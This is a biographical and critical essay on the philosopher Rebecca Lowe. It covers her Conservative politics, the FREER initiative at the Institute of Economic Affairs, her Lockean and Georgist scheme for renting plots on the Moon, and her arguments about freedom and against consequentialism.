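# Rebecca Lowe: from directing FREER at the Institute of Economic Affairs to writing on freedom, flourishing and AI

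## Education, politics and the founding of FREER

Rebecca Lowe is a British political philosopher who writes mainly on freedom, rights and equality. She is Philosophy Senior Research Fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center in the United States, where she also directs a programme for emerging scholars, according to AdamSmithWorks' *Rebecca Lowe*. Before that she spent about ten years in and around Conservative politics, and in 2018 she became founding director of FREER, an initiative for economically and socially liberal ideas housed in the London offices of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA).

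The IEA is a think tank, which in Britain means a private body whose staff study public policy and try to persuade people in power to change it. They write papers, hold debates and dinners, brief MPs and appear in the press. They have no formal authority, so a proposal matters only if a minister or a party takes it up. The IEA dates from 1955 and argues for free markets. Its stated mission was to improve public understanding of the institutions of a free society, especially of what markets can do about economic and social problems (Institute of Economic Affairs, 2005). It has been registered as a charity since August 1969 with the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. Charitable status brings tax advantages but forbids party-political work, a restriction that FREER's critics later stressed.

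The IEA and Lowe both describe themselves as classical liberal. Classical liberalism is the view that individual freedom, the rule of law, free speech and free trade should limit what the state does. Lowe gave much the same list on the podcast Then Do Better, and said the view suits her temperament because she is sceptical of anyone, including herself, who tries to tell her what to do.

### From music to a parliamentary candidacy

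Lowe's father, E. J. Lowe, was a metaphysician, and her mother works on medical ethics. She told Céline Leboeuf in *Rebecca Lowe* that philosophy dominated nearly every conversation at home. But she read music at Magdalene College, Cambridge, and then took a master's in twentieth-century literature, probably at Birkbeck in London, which Policy Exchange's *Rebecca Lowe* lists as her other place of study. She told Aveek Bhattacharya in *An interview with Rebecca Lowe* (February 2020) that aesthetics was the only part of the music degree she really enjoyed, and the master's contributed to a lasting dislike of postmodernism.

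In 2007–08 Lowe worked in London as a researcher for a Conservative MP. She had joined the party because applicants for the job had to be members. In July 2014 the Conservatives chose her as their candidate for City of Durham, her home seat. She was then writing as Rebecca Coulson, and she marked her selection with her first article for ConservativeHome, a news and comment website for Conservative supporters.

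In that article, *Conservatives must reclaim the mantle of niceness from the left*, Coulson (2014) said that she was a Conservative because she was a libertarian, by which she meant a believer in a limited state and limited taxation. She also argued that people give up small amounts of liberty in return for security, in which she included healthcare and education as well as defence. This makes for a larger state than many libertarians would accept. She made a moral argument about welfare, writing that paying people almost enough to live on let them settle for "a borrowed life", whereas work gave them self-worth and a place in society. She applied this argument to County Durham, where she said school leavers should not blame Margaret Thatcher for their joblessness because Harold Wilson had closed four times as many of the area's pits. Her comparison leaves out how much harder it was for miners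 to find other work in the 1980s than in the 1960s.

She came second with 10,157 votes, or 22.2 per cent, against 21,596 for Labour's Roberta Blackman-Woods, according to UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of City of Durham on 7 May 2015*. The Conservative share rose by nine points, which Policy Exchange later described as the party's sixth-biggest increase in the country. UK Parliament's *2010 General Election* shows that the Conservative candidate had come third in 2010 with 6,146 votes. The party's rise to second place owed much to the fall in the Liberal Democrat vote from 17,429 to 5,153, but she also added some 4,000 votes to the Conservative total while the UK Independence Party was gaining ground.

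### The columns and Policy Exchange

For several years Lowe wrote a fortnightly column for ConservativeHome, where she also became an assistant editor. She used the column to discuss what she called ostensibly philosophical questions for a party audience. Readers' comments were mixed, and some readers were baffled.

Her June 2016 column, *It's time to reclaim the term liberalism from the statist left*, is the clearest statement of her politics from those years. Coulson (2016) started from the idea that freedom is humanity's natural state. In her account, people who form a society tacitly consent to give up part of that freedom, and in exchange the community protects their rights, including the right to property. On this view, the bargain justifies the state only as long as its first aim is to leave its citizens as free as possible. But most people never had a real chance to refuse the bargain,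 so living under it is weak evidence that they agreed to it. She did not address this old objection to contract theories.

Most of the column concerned the word "liberal". Lowe observed that in the United States it had come to mean "progressive", and that British usage was drifting the same way. Classical liberals had relied on negative freedom, the absence of interference by others. Some on the British left defended a larger state by appealing to positive freedom, the idea that freedom means being able to act or to direct one's own life, and that the state should help people do so. Lowe found the appeal of this idea understandable "if easily exploitable", and she blamed it for a generation of "illiberal liberals", mostly student activists, who would silence some people in order to free others. She offered no argument that belief in positive freedom leads to support for censorship, and a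 person can believe that the state should pay for schools and clinics in the name of freedom and still oppose every form of censorship.

Lowe argued that conservatism has no intrinsic principles, but defends institutions that work and resists needless change. She saw its alliance with liberalism as a product of history. Her own party, the Conservatives, was therefore only "the best refuge" for a classical liberal, and members who cared about freedom would have to argue for it themselves.

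By the autumn of 2016 she was State and Society Fellow at Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in London, where she convened a research group on political thought. One of her reports, *Clarifying Income Distribution*, disputed the claim that income inequality in Britain had never been greater. It also separated equality from need, arguing that equal incomes do not guarantee high living standards and that the state's duties to the worst-off are a different matter. She persuaded the think tank to take on work about questions arising from the Reformation, including a lunch where the theologian Nigel Biggar and the philosopher Roger Scruton joined politicians. She recalled colleagues telling her to settle down and think about phonics teaching or train gauges. She left in late 2017.

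### Why FREER

People at the IEA and some Conservative politicians had the idea for FREER, and a couple of them approached Lowe after she left Policy Exchange. Lowe called both Lee Rowley and Luke Graham, the two MPs who became its co-chairs, driving forces.

Lowe took the job of directing FREER because she thought British governments had stopped explaining which values their policies served and why those values should take priority. In her view, policy had become technocratic under New Labour and stayed so under David Cameron and Theresa May. Her usual example was welfare under the Coalition, the Conservative–Liberal Democrat government of 2010–15. Conservatives around Iain Duncan Smith, the minister in charge of welfare, had worked on serious arguments for spending less: that benefits can breed dependency, crowd out personal fulfilment and weaken the incentive to work and provide for a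 family. But Lowe said to Bhattacharya that the government had instead told the public, in effect, that the cuts would save money. She thought even the most committed believer in a small state should see that this was hardly an argument. She believed that failing to give better reasons had damaged the government's popularity and perhaps the standing of the institutions themselves.

A defender of the Coalition could answer that saving money was a moral reason in 2010, since a large deficit leaves later taxpayers to pay for it. But that defender would be giving the kind of reason Lowe wanted from ministers, by identifying who is owed something and why. Her claim that voters turned against the cuts because the reasoning was thin is harder to support. She gave no evidence for it, and many voters may simply have disliked the cuts. She had also made the dependency argument herself as a candidate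 in 2014, so she was asking the government to state publicly what she already believed.

She thought political philosophy could help with this because it trains people to reason rigorously and because philosophers have been working for centuries on justice, fairness, equality and freedom. Her charitable explanation for why politicians make so little use of it was that they may lack the time, and that broadcasters want a single combative line. Her uncharitable explanation was that they may want power more than they want to do any good.

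### Launch and output

FREER launched in Westminster in March 2018. In a ConservativeHome column that day, Lowe presented it as a response to Brexit and to Jeremy Corbyn's Labour Party. She argued that leaving the European Union would return whole areas of policy to British politicians, who would have to decide what sort of society they wanted, and that Labour was pulling opinion towards state intervention. She doubted that a good society must rest on any single value but could think of no better practical starting point than freedom. She also distinguished free markets from the corporate favouritism that gives capitalism a bad name. She wrote that FREER would differ from other groups by embracing social and economic liberalism together.

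In the inaugural paper, Rowley and Graham urged liberals to argue from first principles again. Liz Truss, then a Treasury minister and briefly prime minister in 2022, spoke at the launch, as did the journalist James Forsyth. Truss took a different tone when she promoted the event on Twitter, hailing a generation of "#Uber-riding #Airbnb-ing #Deliveroo-eating #freedomfighters", and the left mocked her for it.

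FREER published policy papers, most of them written by MPs, on subjects such as housing, technology, education and immigration. It also published more philosophical work of a kind that Lowe said few think tanks publish. This included papers on free speech and on capitalism, an article by the philosopher David Oderberg on conscientious objection in healthcare, and Lowe's own paper on democracy.

The paper that drew the most notice was *Unlocking Blockchain*, written by Eddie Hughes, the Conservative MP for Walsall North, and published in July 2018. A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers, none of which can alter it unnoticed. Hughes wanted a chief blockchain officer to coordinate the government's use of the technology, an international blockchain competition based in Britain, and a long-term target for departments to save one per cent through blockchain and similar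 tools. City A.M., in *Tory MP says UK needs a chief blockchain officer*, put the possible saving at up to £8 billion. LondonLovesBusiness, in *Should the government appoint a chief blockchain officer*, also reported his claim that the technology would increase individual freedom. The Journal of the British Blockchain Association reprinted the paper that year, with Hughes, Graham, Rowley and Lowe among the authors.

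David Gerard, a long-standing critic of cryptocurrency, strongly criticised the paper in *Eddie Hughes MP's think tank report on why the UK needs a chief blockchain officer* (Gerard, 2018). He pointed out that the Estonian system that had so impressed Hughes was not a blockchain, and that cryptocurrency, which was supposed to remove financial middlemen, had recreated them less competently. He allowed that Estonia might have done something worth studying. The paper also fits poorly with Lowe's purposes. She had objected that the Coalition offered savings in place of reasons, yet FREER's best-known publication centred on a savings target. Graham (2018) promoted it on ConservativeHome under the headline *Ministers should pursue the savings offered by embracing new technology*, but he also connected it to a principle, "free to decide", one of FREER's four tenets along with "free to aspire", "free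 to be" and "free to create". By that he meant a "sleeker state" that concentrates on the services people need most and leaves them more room to succeed.

Lowe seems to have valued FREER's discussions at least as much as its papers. She ran private dinners where secretaries of state and other politicians discussed the morality of tax, Adam Smith's views on the purpose of education, and the role of consequentialism in policy. Consequentialism, which she rejects, is the theory that acts are right or wrong only because of their outcomes. In her experience, politicians think better when they spend an evening away from their official papers. FREER also took a debate about free speech on a small tour of universities, where she found students keen. It made podcasts too, mostly with visiting economists, and she thought the best was one with the science writer Matt Ridley on AI and ethics.

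Lowe acknowledged that her attempt to reach beyond one party largely failed. A Labour MP spoke at an event and some Liberal Democrats helped, but she told Bhattacharya it was hard enough to get Conservatives to commit themselves to classical liberalism, "never mind the others".

### How much FREER changed

Bhattacharya asked what effect this had had. Lowe replied that much of what FREER had pushed for was now happening: free ports were at the top of the government's agenda, the apprenticeship levy was changing, and ministers were paying more attention to localism and the North of England. But she added that other think tanks had also published on free ports and that "correlation isn't causation".

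A free port is a zone that the authorities treat as outside the country for customs purposes, so firms can store or process goods there and pay tariffs only when the goods enter the domestic market. In *The future of freeports*, the Adam Smith Institute traces its proposal for British free ports to 1981, thirty-seven years before FREER existed. Six opened in the years that followed. The institute has pressed for a bolder version but acknowledged that some academic economists expect free ports mainly to divert activity from elsewhere.

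The other examples are no stronger, because FREER joined each argument when it was already well under way. The apprenticeship levy, a charge on large employers that pays for training, began in 2017, and employers were soon lobbying to change it. Parliament had passed the Localism Act in 2011, and George Osborne, as chancellor, had announced his "Northern Powerhouse" in 2014. Evidence that FREER changed the outcome of any of these arguments would be a minister or an official who took a proposal from one of its papers, and Lowe named none.

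Bhattacharya remarked that Lowe had answered with a typical think-tank list of policies, and asked about the larger aim of changing how politicians argue. She claimed less success there, saying it was not yet clear whether Boris Johnson's government was any kind of freedom government, and that Johnson himself seemed to deal with things one at a time. Her hopes were for the Conservative MPs first elected in 2017, several of whom had taken part in FREER and might resist technocratic habits later. If the dinners changed how some of those MPs reasoned, the effect would be nearly impossible to trace.

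### Conservative MPs and charity law

FREER's closeness to the Conservative Party drew criticism almost from the start. In *Making the IEA 'Freer' to espouse Tory ideology*, a column for the left-wing Morning Star, Solomon Hughes counted Truss and fifteen other Conservative MPs as its parliamentary supporters and noted that its forthcoming pamphlets were also by Conservative MPs. On its website, FREER described its independence from the IEA in about 240 words but conceded that its staff were legally IEA staff. The IEA had registered the website, and the telephone number belonged to the IEA's communications director. Hughes concluded that the arrangement let a charity run what was really a Conservative project and gave the MPs a new brand free of the IEA's history of taking tobacco money.

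The facts about staff and premises are hard to dispute, since FREER published the main ones itself. The legal conclusion is Hughes's own. He cited no ruling against FREER and printed no reply from the IEA. Lowe had written on launch day that each paper expressed its author's opinion alone. That answers a charge that FREER imposed a shared view, but not the charge that all the authors came from one side. The arrangement also had a precedent. Truss had earlier founded the Free Enterprise Group, which had 38 Conservative MPs as members by December 2013 and received administrative support from the IEA, as Tobacco Tactics' *Free Enterprise Group* documents.

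About a year into the pandemic, after FREER had ended, the IEA and a sister body, the IEA Forum, launched the Free Market Forum with more than 40 MPs as supporters, all of them Conservatives. Greg Smith, one of its co-chairs, said it followed the Free Enterprise Group and FREER, and Rowley and Graham joined its advisory board. The announcement referred to free enterprise and social freedom, much as FREER had.

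The IEA's own dealings with the regulator have been about other matters. In 2018 the Charity Commission stepped in over *Plan A+*, an IEA paper on trade after Brexit. The dispute ended in a settlement, and Tylecote (2021) covers it from the IEA's side in two chapters of *The new trade route*. In March 2024 the Good Law Project, a campaigning legal group, complained to the Commission on behalf of three opposition MPs and others that the IEA held extremist views and broke the rules on political campaigning. The grounds the group set out in *MPs launch complaint against Institute of Economic Affairs* included the IEA's backing for offshoots such as the IEA Forum, which had helped to launch FREER's successor.

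The IEA dismissed the complaint as a "vexatious publicity stunt" with nothing new in it (Civil Society, *MPs urge Commission to investigate charitable think tank*). The Commission declined to investigate (Civil Society, *Charity Commission rejects MPs' call to investigate think tank*, 2024), and the IEA called the decision a clear victory for freedom of expression. The Good Law Project complained again on 1 April 2026, alleging persistent breaches of charity law (*Formal complaint over rightwing think-tank's 'war of ideas'*, 2026).

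The IEA now has one formal separation from party politics. When Lord Frost, a former Conservative minister, became its director general in January 2026, he gave up the party whip (his membership of the Conservative group in the House of Lords). The IEA explained when announcing his appointment that he would do so as the head of a charity. Lord Hannan, who succeeded him in June, did the same, as City A.M. reported in *Lord Hannan made IEA chief*.

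### Leaving party politics

Lowe had left FREER long before this. She was still its director in October 2018, when the Battle of Ideas, a London debating festival, listed her in *Rebecca Lowe* as a speaker in sessions on libertarianism and on Brexit and the law. By February 2020 she was research director at an investment company and belonged to no political party.

On Then Do Better, Lowe explained why she would not stand for Parliament again. She cited the invasion of privacy and the duty to follow a party line, which she thought she would have been bad at anyway. The party had also changed since 2015, when she had found it fairly liberal on both social and economic questions, a combination that had since become rare. She had once believed that most people enter politics for good reasons, but came to think she had underestimated how many want power. Still, she admires friends who are MPs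 and thinks their work is necessary. The experience taught her that she most liked sitting in a small room with philosophy books and talking to people about them. By the time she spoke to Bhattacharya, she was already studying part-time for a doctorate at King's College London.

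## Doctoral work on property and later research posts

Lowe wrote her thesis at King's College London on moral property rights, and had just finished it when the Institute of Art and Ideas profiled her in about 2022. A moral property right is a claim to own something that holds whether or not the law recognises it. If a government passes a law giving a family's farm to a minister's cousin, the family loses its legal right, but most people would say that the family still has a claim to the farm and that the minister has wronged them. Anyone who believes in such rights has to explain where they come from. It is fairly easy to see why people have a special claim over their own bodies, but harder to see why someone can own a field, because ownership obliges everyone else to keep off without their agreement.

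Lowe thinks private property makes societies richer, which is a common argument for it, but she rejects consequentialism and so cannot rest her whole case on that. If good outcomes were all that justified ownership, an owner's claim would lapse whenever somebody else could put the thing to better use. She turned instead to John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher whose account of property classical liberals still debate.

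### Locke's argument and Lowe's

Locke believed that God gave the world to humankind in common. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he therefore had to explain how anyone could come to own part of it "without any express compact of all the commoners". Pomona College's *Locke on Property* (2024) starts from this question.

Locke began with the premise that each person owns his own person. Olsthoorn (2020) reads this as a claim against other human beings only, since Locke also thought that God owns our lives. If a man owns his person, he owns his labour. When he picks wild apples or ploughs unclaimed ground, he mixes his labour with them. Since nobody else has a right to that labour, nobody else has a right to what he has mixed it with. He doesn't need anyone's consent, and Locke remarked that people who waited for it would have starved.

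Locke required the worker to leave "enough, and as good" for others and to take no more than he can use before it spoils. Elsewhere, Locke wrote that a person in extreme want has a right to part of another's surplus.

The mixing step is the weakest. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher broadly sympathetic to Locke, asked in 1974 why someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea does not simply lose the juice. The condition about leaving enough for others is also a problem. Locke could point to vast tracts of land he regarded as unclaimed, but where land is scarce, every plot one person takes leaves less for the next.

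Lowe wanted better Lockean arguments, and on The Planetary Society's podcast *Space Policy Edition* (2025) she described one from her thesis. It draws on John Finnis, a legal philosopher in the natural law tradition, which bases morality on what is objectively good for human beings. Lowe said that everyone has an interest in other people flourishing, partly because treating others badly is bad for the person who does it. Every group, even two people in conversation, also has a common good, which lies in its shared purpose and guides its members' decisions. On Finnis's view, individual rights are part of the common good, so the two do not conflict. Applied to property, this would mean that a community does well partly by respecting its members' claims to their homes and tools.

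This argument avoids both the puzzle about mixing and the appeal to prosperity. It gives a reason to respect whatever property rights people have, but it doesn't settle which rights those are. Villagers who farmed all their land in common and owned only their clothes and tools could accept it in full.

Lowe made two further points on the podcast that might help. The first was that you cannot eat an apple without having a private property right in it, though she allowed that this may be controversial. Locke had also used apples, asking when the fruit became the gatherer's if not when he picked it. A critic could answer that a guest needs only the host's permission to eat an apple. Her second, democratic point was that people are entitled to a say in how their society arranges property, and that because private property is justified and effective, denying it to them wrongs them. This assumes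 the justification the thesis set out to find, and people who get a say may vote for less private property.

### A plot on the Moon

Lowe was interested in space as a place to apply these ideas without the history that complicates them on Earth. In *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, published in the December 2022 issue of the American magazine Reason, she called that complication the "justified acquisition problem". Almost everything on Earth has passed through a chain of owners, and many chains include a theft or a gap in the records. If someone early in the chain acquired the property unjustly, even an honest later buyer may lack a full claim to it. The problem is worst for those who take property rights most seriously, since they have to explain why their own rights matter when an earlier victim's did not.

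Nobody owns the Moon yet, but Lowe expects whoever gets there first to claim it. She accepts that being first counts for something. British colonisers wronged Aboriginal Australians when they declared the country "terra nullius", or nobody's land. But she argues that the Aboriginal claim rested on much more than arriving first, because the land was also their home and livelihood. She thinks it would have been wrong for the Soviet Union to own the Moon for ever just because it landed a spacecraft there first.

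She had set out her alternative that February in a paper for the Adam Smith Institute, *Space invaders* (2022). In the Reason article she illustrated it with an imaginary company, Moon Maneuvers, which wants a plot for adventure holidays. It would compete for the plot by offering "rent", at a rate that varies with supply and demand. If it won with an offer of £10 million a year (the sums are illustrative), it would hold the plot for a limited term, could use it for any morally justifiable purpose, and would keep all the profit it made there. When the term ended it would have to compete again, and a rival offering £12 million could replace it. The length of the term would depend on the market, the use of the land and rules that the system's users would settle.

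The rent would go into a fund, which would spend it mainly on enabling more people to compete for plots, for instance by supporting space programmes and science education. Holders whose work serves certain causes would get some of their rent back. A firm on the next plot might pay £8 million if its research improved food growing, £2 million less than Moon Maneuvers, which would get no rebate. The fund would spend that £2 million on the causes that Moon Maneuvers' holidays don't serve.

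Lowe took the idea of the rent from Henry George, the nineteenth-century American political economist. George held that people should own what they produce, but that the value of land belongs to everyone because no one made it. His followers favour a tax on the value of the site alone, excluding anything built on it. Two neighbours with equally good sites pay the same, even if one has built a hotel and the other has let the weeds grow. No one pays more for being productive, which is also why Moon Maneuvers keeps its profits.

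Lowe takes the conditions from Locke. Useful land near Earth is scarce, so a permanent owner would not leave enough and as good for others, and Lowe relies on the limited term and the fund to make up for this. She connects the rebates for relieving poverty to the same condition, and those for conservation to Locke's rule against spoilage. The second connection is loose, since Locke was thinking mostly of waste, such as hoarded fruit rotting. Lowe makes little use of his central claim, that labour creates ownership. Moon Maneuvers, for example, pays for its plot and could lose it however hard its staff had worked there.

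Lowe has given two accounts of why the company owes rent. In the article she wrote that it seems best to think of the Moon as morally "unheld". On the podcast she said that the holder pays humankind because "we equally own it". If all of us own the Moon, the rent is easy to explain, but a majority of the owners might prefer to keep it as a park. If nobody owns it, the company takes nothing from anyone by settling there, and the case for rent has to rest on other people's chance to acquire land later. Lowe usually argues this second way, saying that everyone has an equal potential right to land in space and that it would be wrong for the few who can use that right now to shut out the rest. This argument supports a limited term better than it supports any particular level of rent.

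### The Outer Space Treaty

The scheme would need a change in international law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which 112 countries had joined when Lowe wrote for Reason, forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Lowe notes that almost everyone reads the ban as covering individuals too, though some lawyers have argued that it leaves them free to stake claims. It is less clear whether a company may own what it extracts, such as ore or ice. The treaty also guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies, which is hard to reconcile with fencing off a plot.

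Lowe thinks states could get round this by amending the treaty, replacing it, or establishing a peremptory norm, a rule of international law that overrides treaties. She thinks agreement among the United States, Russia and China is unlikely. She reads the Artemis Accords, a non-binding American-led agreement on conduct in space, as an attempt to establish such a norm. That would be very hard, because states as a whole must accept that nobody may depart from a peremptory norm. The recognised examples are mostly prohibitions, such as those on genocide and slavery, and a permission to hold land on the Moon would be an odd addition. FT Chinese's *Lunar property rights* called privatising the Moon "a long shot, to put it mildly".

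Even with a new treaty, somebody would have to collect the rent and evict holders whose terms had expired. Lowe admitted on the podcast that the scheme would be hard to put into practice and left enforcement to the lawyers. This is a serious omission because one of her aims is to restrain authoritarian rulers who ignore international law while others obey it. She also expects that particular nations would first acquire the plots or be assigned them, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Privatize space to boost discovery and alleviate poverty*. If the nations that arrive first get the best land to rent out, the scheme would bring back the first-come, first-served rule she wanted to avoid.

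### Billionaires and the fund

The paper's sharpest criticism came from the left. Jacobin's *Keep Capitalists Off the Moon* (2022) called private property on the moon a blueprint for expanding the power of the world's plutocrats, but found Lowe's argument "intellectually quite rigorous" and consistent with classical liberalism. Tribune (2022) predicted that capitalism in space would reproduce the extreme inequalities of capitalism on Earth. PERC, a political economy research centre in London, placed the paper in a long line of similar proposals from free-market think tanks, including the Cato Institute.

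Lowe had built part of her reply into the scheme, under which no billionaire could hold land permanently and each would pay towards training future rivals. On the podcast, she also answered the complaint that the rich should spend their money on something better than rockets. She said they would probably buy "another motorboat or another island" instead, and that their flights at least produce knowledge.

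That is a fair point about spending, but Jacobin's complaint was about power. The first bidders would be the same few people, because nobody else can get there, and by the time their terms ended they would have the bases, the equipment and the experience. A newcomer would have to outbid them and also pay to start from nothing. If the old holder loses the buildings when a plot changes hands, no one will build much towards the end of a term, and if the new holder must buy them, newcomers face a still higher price. The fund could offset these advantages only if it were very large, and science education takes decades to produce a competitor. Still, a permanent claim by whoever lands first would be worse on all these counts, and Lowe expects that outcome if governments do nothing.

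### The value of space activity

Lowe returned to the subject in *The value of space activity* (2024), published in the IEA's journal, Economic Affairs. She restated the Moon scheme in one paragraph, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted, but she mainly asked what makes going to space worthwhile.

She began with the size of the space economy, which is uncertain. Estimates for 2016 ran from $166.8 billion to $350 billion, depending largely on whether analysts counted things like car satnavs. The World Economic Forum expects it to reach between $1.4 trillion and $2.3 trillion by 2035, but Lowe pointed out that forecasters tend to leave out likely costs to society. She also noted how few people take part directly. Only 16 countries can launch a spacecraft, and by 2021 only about 570 people had spent time in space.

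She then turned to happiness and knowledge, which she treats as objectively good for human beings. She presents mixed evidence on happiness. The Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti wrote of joy aboard the International Space Station, but the actor William Shatner came back from his flight grieving. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded on live television in 1986, many American children dreamed about it. Her case for knowledge is stronger. Research in orbit has helped medicine, and satellite images exposed China's detention camps for Uyghurs. But military space budgets grew by 18 per cent in 2023, to $57 billion, and she concluded that how much good knowledge from space does will depend on how people use it.

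The last part concerns animals, plants, natural resources and any extraterrestrial life. Lowe suggests that people look after what they own and use. She treats the debris around Earth as a free-rider problem, in which each operator leaves its rubbish for others to deal with. She also considers whether extraterrestrials might gain from our friendship.

Much of this is about outcomes. She can weigh benefits and still be a critic of consequentialism, as long as she does not let them override rights. The article offers no way to compare space with other uses of the money. On the podcast she acknowledged that British critics would rather fund the National Health Service, and said it was easy to justify humankind exploring space but harder to justify Britain having its own space programme.

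### Posts since FREER

In 2020, Lowe was research director at an investment company that deals in patient capital, money from investors who will wait years for a return. She still worked with it as a consultant in about 2022, when her main post, according to a UEForum profile, was Senior Reader at the Canterbury Institute in Oxford. The profile also listed a chapter on the democratic state's duty of transparency, for a book on political philosophy in the pandemic, and an encyclopedia entry on Locke's conception of justice.

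By autumn 2024 she was working with AstroAnalytica, a space consultancy, where her title is Consulting Space Philosopher. The Planetary Society's profile of her, probably written for her podcast appearance in March 2025, lists both that role and her fellowship at Mercatus. At Mercatus she is also Director of Emerging Scholars. She told Leboeuf that under her contract she spends 60 per cent of her time reading and writing philosophy and 40 per cent running the scholars' programme. She thinks this arrangement is rare, since most philosophers have heavy teaching and administrative duties.

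The post also frees her from having to publish in philosophy journals, which academics usually depend on for jobs and promotion. She told Leboeuf she is not currently interested in doing so because she finds the general set-up "morally and intellectually lacking", though she did not say why. She publishes instead in a Substack newsletter called *the ends don't justify the means*, which was running by March 2025. Later that year she started a podcast, *Working Definition*, in which she and a guest try to define a philosophical concept. She expects blogs to matter more to philosophy as AI weakens universities' hold on academic work.

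Journals have a specialist read the whole argument and look for mistakes before publication, which newsletters usually don't. Lowe said on the Planetary Society's podcast, while discussing scientists, that however clever people are, they benefit from having others test their ideas. Newsletter readers can do some of that testing, and much faster than a journal's referees, but they don't have to finish the piece.

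## Freedom, the good life and new technology

Writing for ConservativeHome in 2016, Lowe took the usual classical-liberal side and defended negative freedom against positive freedom. A woman has the negative freedom to leave her village if nobody stops her, but she may lack the positive freedom to leave if she has a broken leg or no money. Lowe has since come to think this distinction is sometimes unhelpful. She told Juliette Sellgren in *How Definitions Change Debates* (2025) that Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher who made the two terms famous, meant something quite specific about the intentions behind government action, and that people now use his terms too simply.

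### The person who is free

Libertarians and many liberals define freedom as non-interference or non-coercion. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, define it as non-domination. On their view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Lowe cares about all of these things, but she thinks such definitions describe what other people refrain from doing and leave out the person who is free. Nobody coerces a stone, yet it would be odd to call it free, since it can't do anything freely. Similarly, she argues that people who say Belgium isn't free mean that its laws stop Belgians from acting freely, because Belgium itself is not the kind of thing that acts.

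A defender of negative freedom could answer that the definition was always meant for people, not stones. Lowe's own account partly supports this answer. She relies on the American philosopher Gerald MacCallum, who argued that claims about freedom generally have three parts: a person, an obstacle, and something the person is free to do or become. A journalist who is free from censorship, for example, is free from it to publish. If MacCallum is right, negative and positive freedom are the same idea with the emphasis on different parts. Lowe's complaint is then mostly that a definition that mentions only interference doesn't explain why interference matters, which is because of what it stops someone from doing.

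Lowe's own definition of being free is "being able to do things of your own accord". Like Locke, she means the capacity to deliberate, choose and act on the choice. This is different from doing what one wants. She almost always wants a doughnut, for example, but often freely decides not to eat it. She also imagines an evil demon that makes her say "I want the donut" whenever someone offers her one. The words may be true, but she hasn't decided to say them, so she isn't speaking freely.

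Lowe distinguishes three kinds of obstacle to speaking freely. A person may lack the capacity to speak, because of the demon or a broken jaw. She may have the capacity but no opportunity to use it, because she is alone in a forest or kidnappers have locked her in a box. Or she may have both but keep quiet because she expects to suffer for speaking. Lowe counts coercion as the third kind. A gunman who orders someone to say that economics is greater than philosophy can threaten her only because she is able to say it and able to refuse.

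Her definition has trouble with coercion, though. Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has deliberated, made a sensible choice and acted on it. Thomas Hobbes concluded from similar cases that people act freely even when they act from fear. Lowe thinks the victim is in an important sense not free, but "of your own accord" doesn't explain why without a further account of which threats make a choice unfree. Her second heading has a related problem, since it covers both the hiker lost in the forest and the prisoner in the box. Neither can talk to anyone, but somebody has wronged the prisoner. Any theory of what governments may do has to distinguish the two cases, which the negative definitions do easily.

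Lowe's most contentious claim is that doing something freely is always valuable, even when the act is horrible, such as torturing a cat. She thinks one can judge the value of doing it freely separately from the torture itself, which she does not think has any value. She told Sellgren she was willing to "bite the bullet" on this.

Most people would think worse of a man who tortured a cat by choice than of one whose hands the demon was moving. Lowe can reply that this is a judgement about the man and his cruelty, and that we can only make it because the act was his own. But her separation of the two values shows only that her claim is consistent and gives no reason to believe it. She could say instead that the capacity to act freely is precious and that nobody can have it without being able to misuse it. That would explain why she wants a society where people remain free to choose badly, without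 requiring her to find anything good in a particular act of torture.

### The argument with Tyler Cowen

In August 2025 Lowe discussed freedom on her podcast with Tyler Cowen, an economist and a colleague at Mercatus. Cowen published excerpts on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in the post *Philosophy of freedom podcast with philosopher Rebecca Lowe*. He thinks there are many notions of freedom, perhaps 57, but that the positive and negative kinds are by far the most important, because a political system can at least try to provide them and more people understand them. In his view, a society that manages both reasonably well has probably succeeded, and he "wouldn't be too fussy about the others".

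After the main discussion, Cowen suggested that he and Lowe wanted to defend roughly the same societies, but that she wanted to do it by building up a metaphysics (an account of what a person is and what it is to act), while he was "always trying to push the metaphysics out the door". Lowe replied, "This is my life!"

The best argument for Cowen's side is that people who will never agree about metaphysics can agree about politics. A Catholic who believes in the soul and a neuroscientist who doubts free will can both oppose censorship. If the case for a free press depended on a theory of action, anyone who rejected the theory would have a reason to give up the free press. The American political philosopher John Rawls similarly argued that a conception of justice for a divided society should be political, not metaphysical.

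Lowe's best reply is that Cowen can't avoid metaphysics entirely. Freedom has to belong to someone, and saying who has it means assuming something about what sort of creature can be free. This assumption matters little with healthy adults but a good deal with small children or people in comas. It would also matter if a government manipulated its citizens so well that they never wanted to do anything it disliked, a case neither of them raises in the excerpts. The government would never have to interfere with them, and they could do everything they wanted. To explain what had gone wrong, Cowen would need some idea of what makes a decision a person's own. Lowe suspected that he already had one, and suggested that by positive freedom he might mean "something like an agent-focused framing of freedom".

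Cowen has the stronger argument about constitutions, since countries have protected speech for centuries without settling what the will is. But the manipulated citizens are a problem for his view, and Lowe can explain what is wrong with their situation. Her account may need less metaphysics than she would like. Courts regularly decide, without a theory of action, whether an old man signed a will freely or under a relative's influence.

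### Against consequentialism

Lowe has also long argued against consequentialism. Her main objection is that it permits, and sometimes requires, morally repugnant acts. On Then Do Better, she and the host, Ben Yeoh, discussed the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who has defended infanticide in some circumstances. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism according to which people should produce as much well-being as possible. Lowe admitted to caricaturing Singer's position slightly, but said that something has gone wrong when an argument ends in favour of killing the baby.

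Consequentialists have two standard replies. Some say that people should follow the rules that do the most good over time, including one against killing babies. Others say that revulsion is a poor guide, since people once felt it about interracial marriage. Lowe's own view about the cat will also repel many people, and she does not take that as proof it is wrong. But her complaint against consequentialism is about what it allows people to do, and she never says that anyone may torture the cat.

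Following the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire, she also argues that nobody can be partly consequentialist. Consequentialism is "a totalizing moral theory", so a minister can't use it for one policy problem and believe in rights for the next. Yeoh pointed out that Cowen describes himself as two-thirds utilitarian, which is impossible on Lowe's view.

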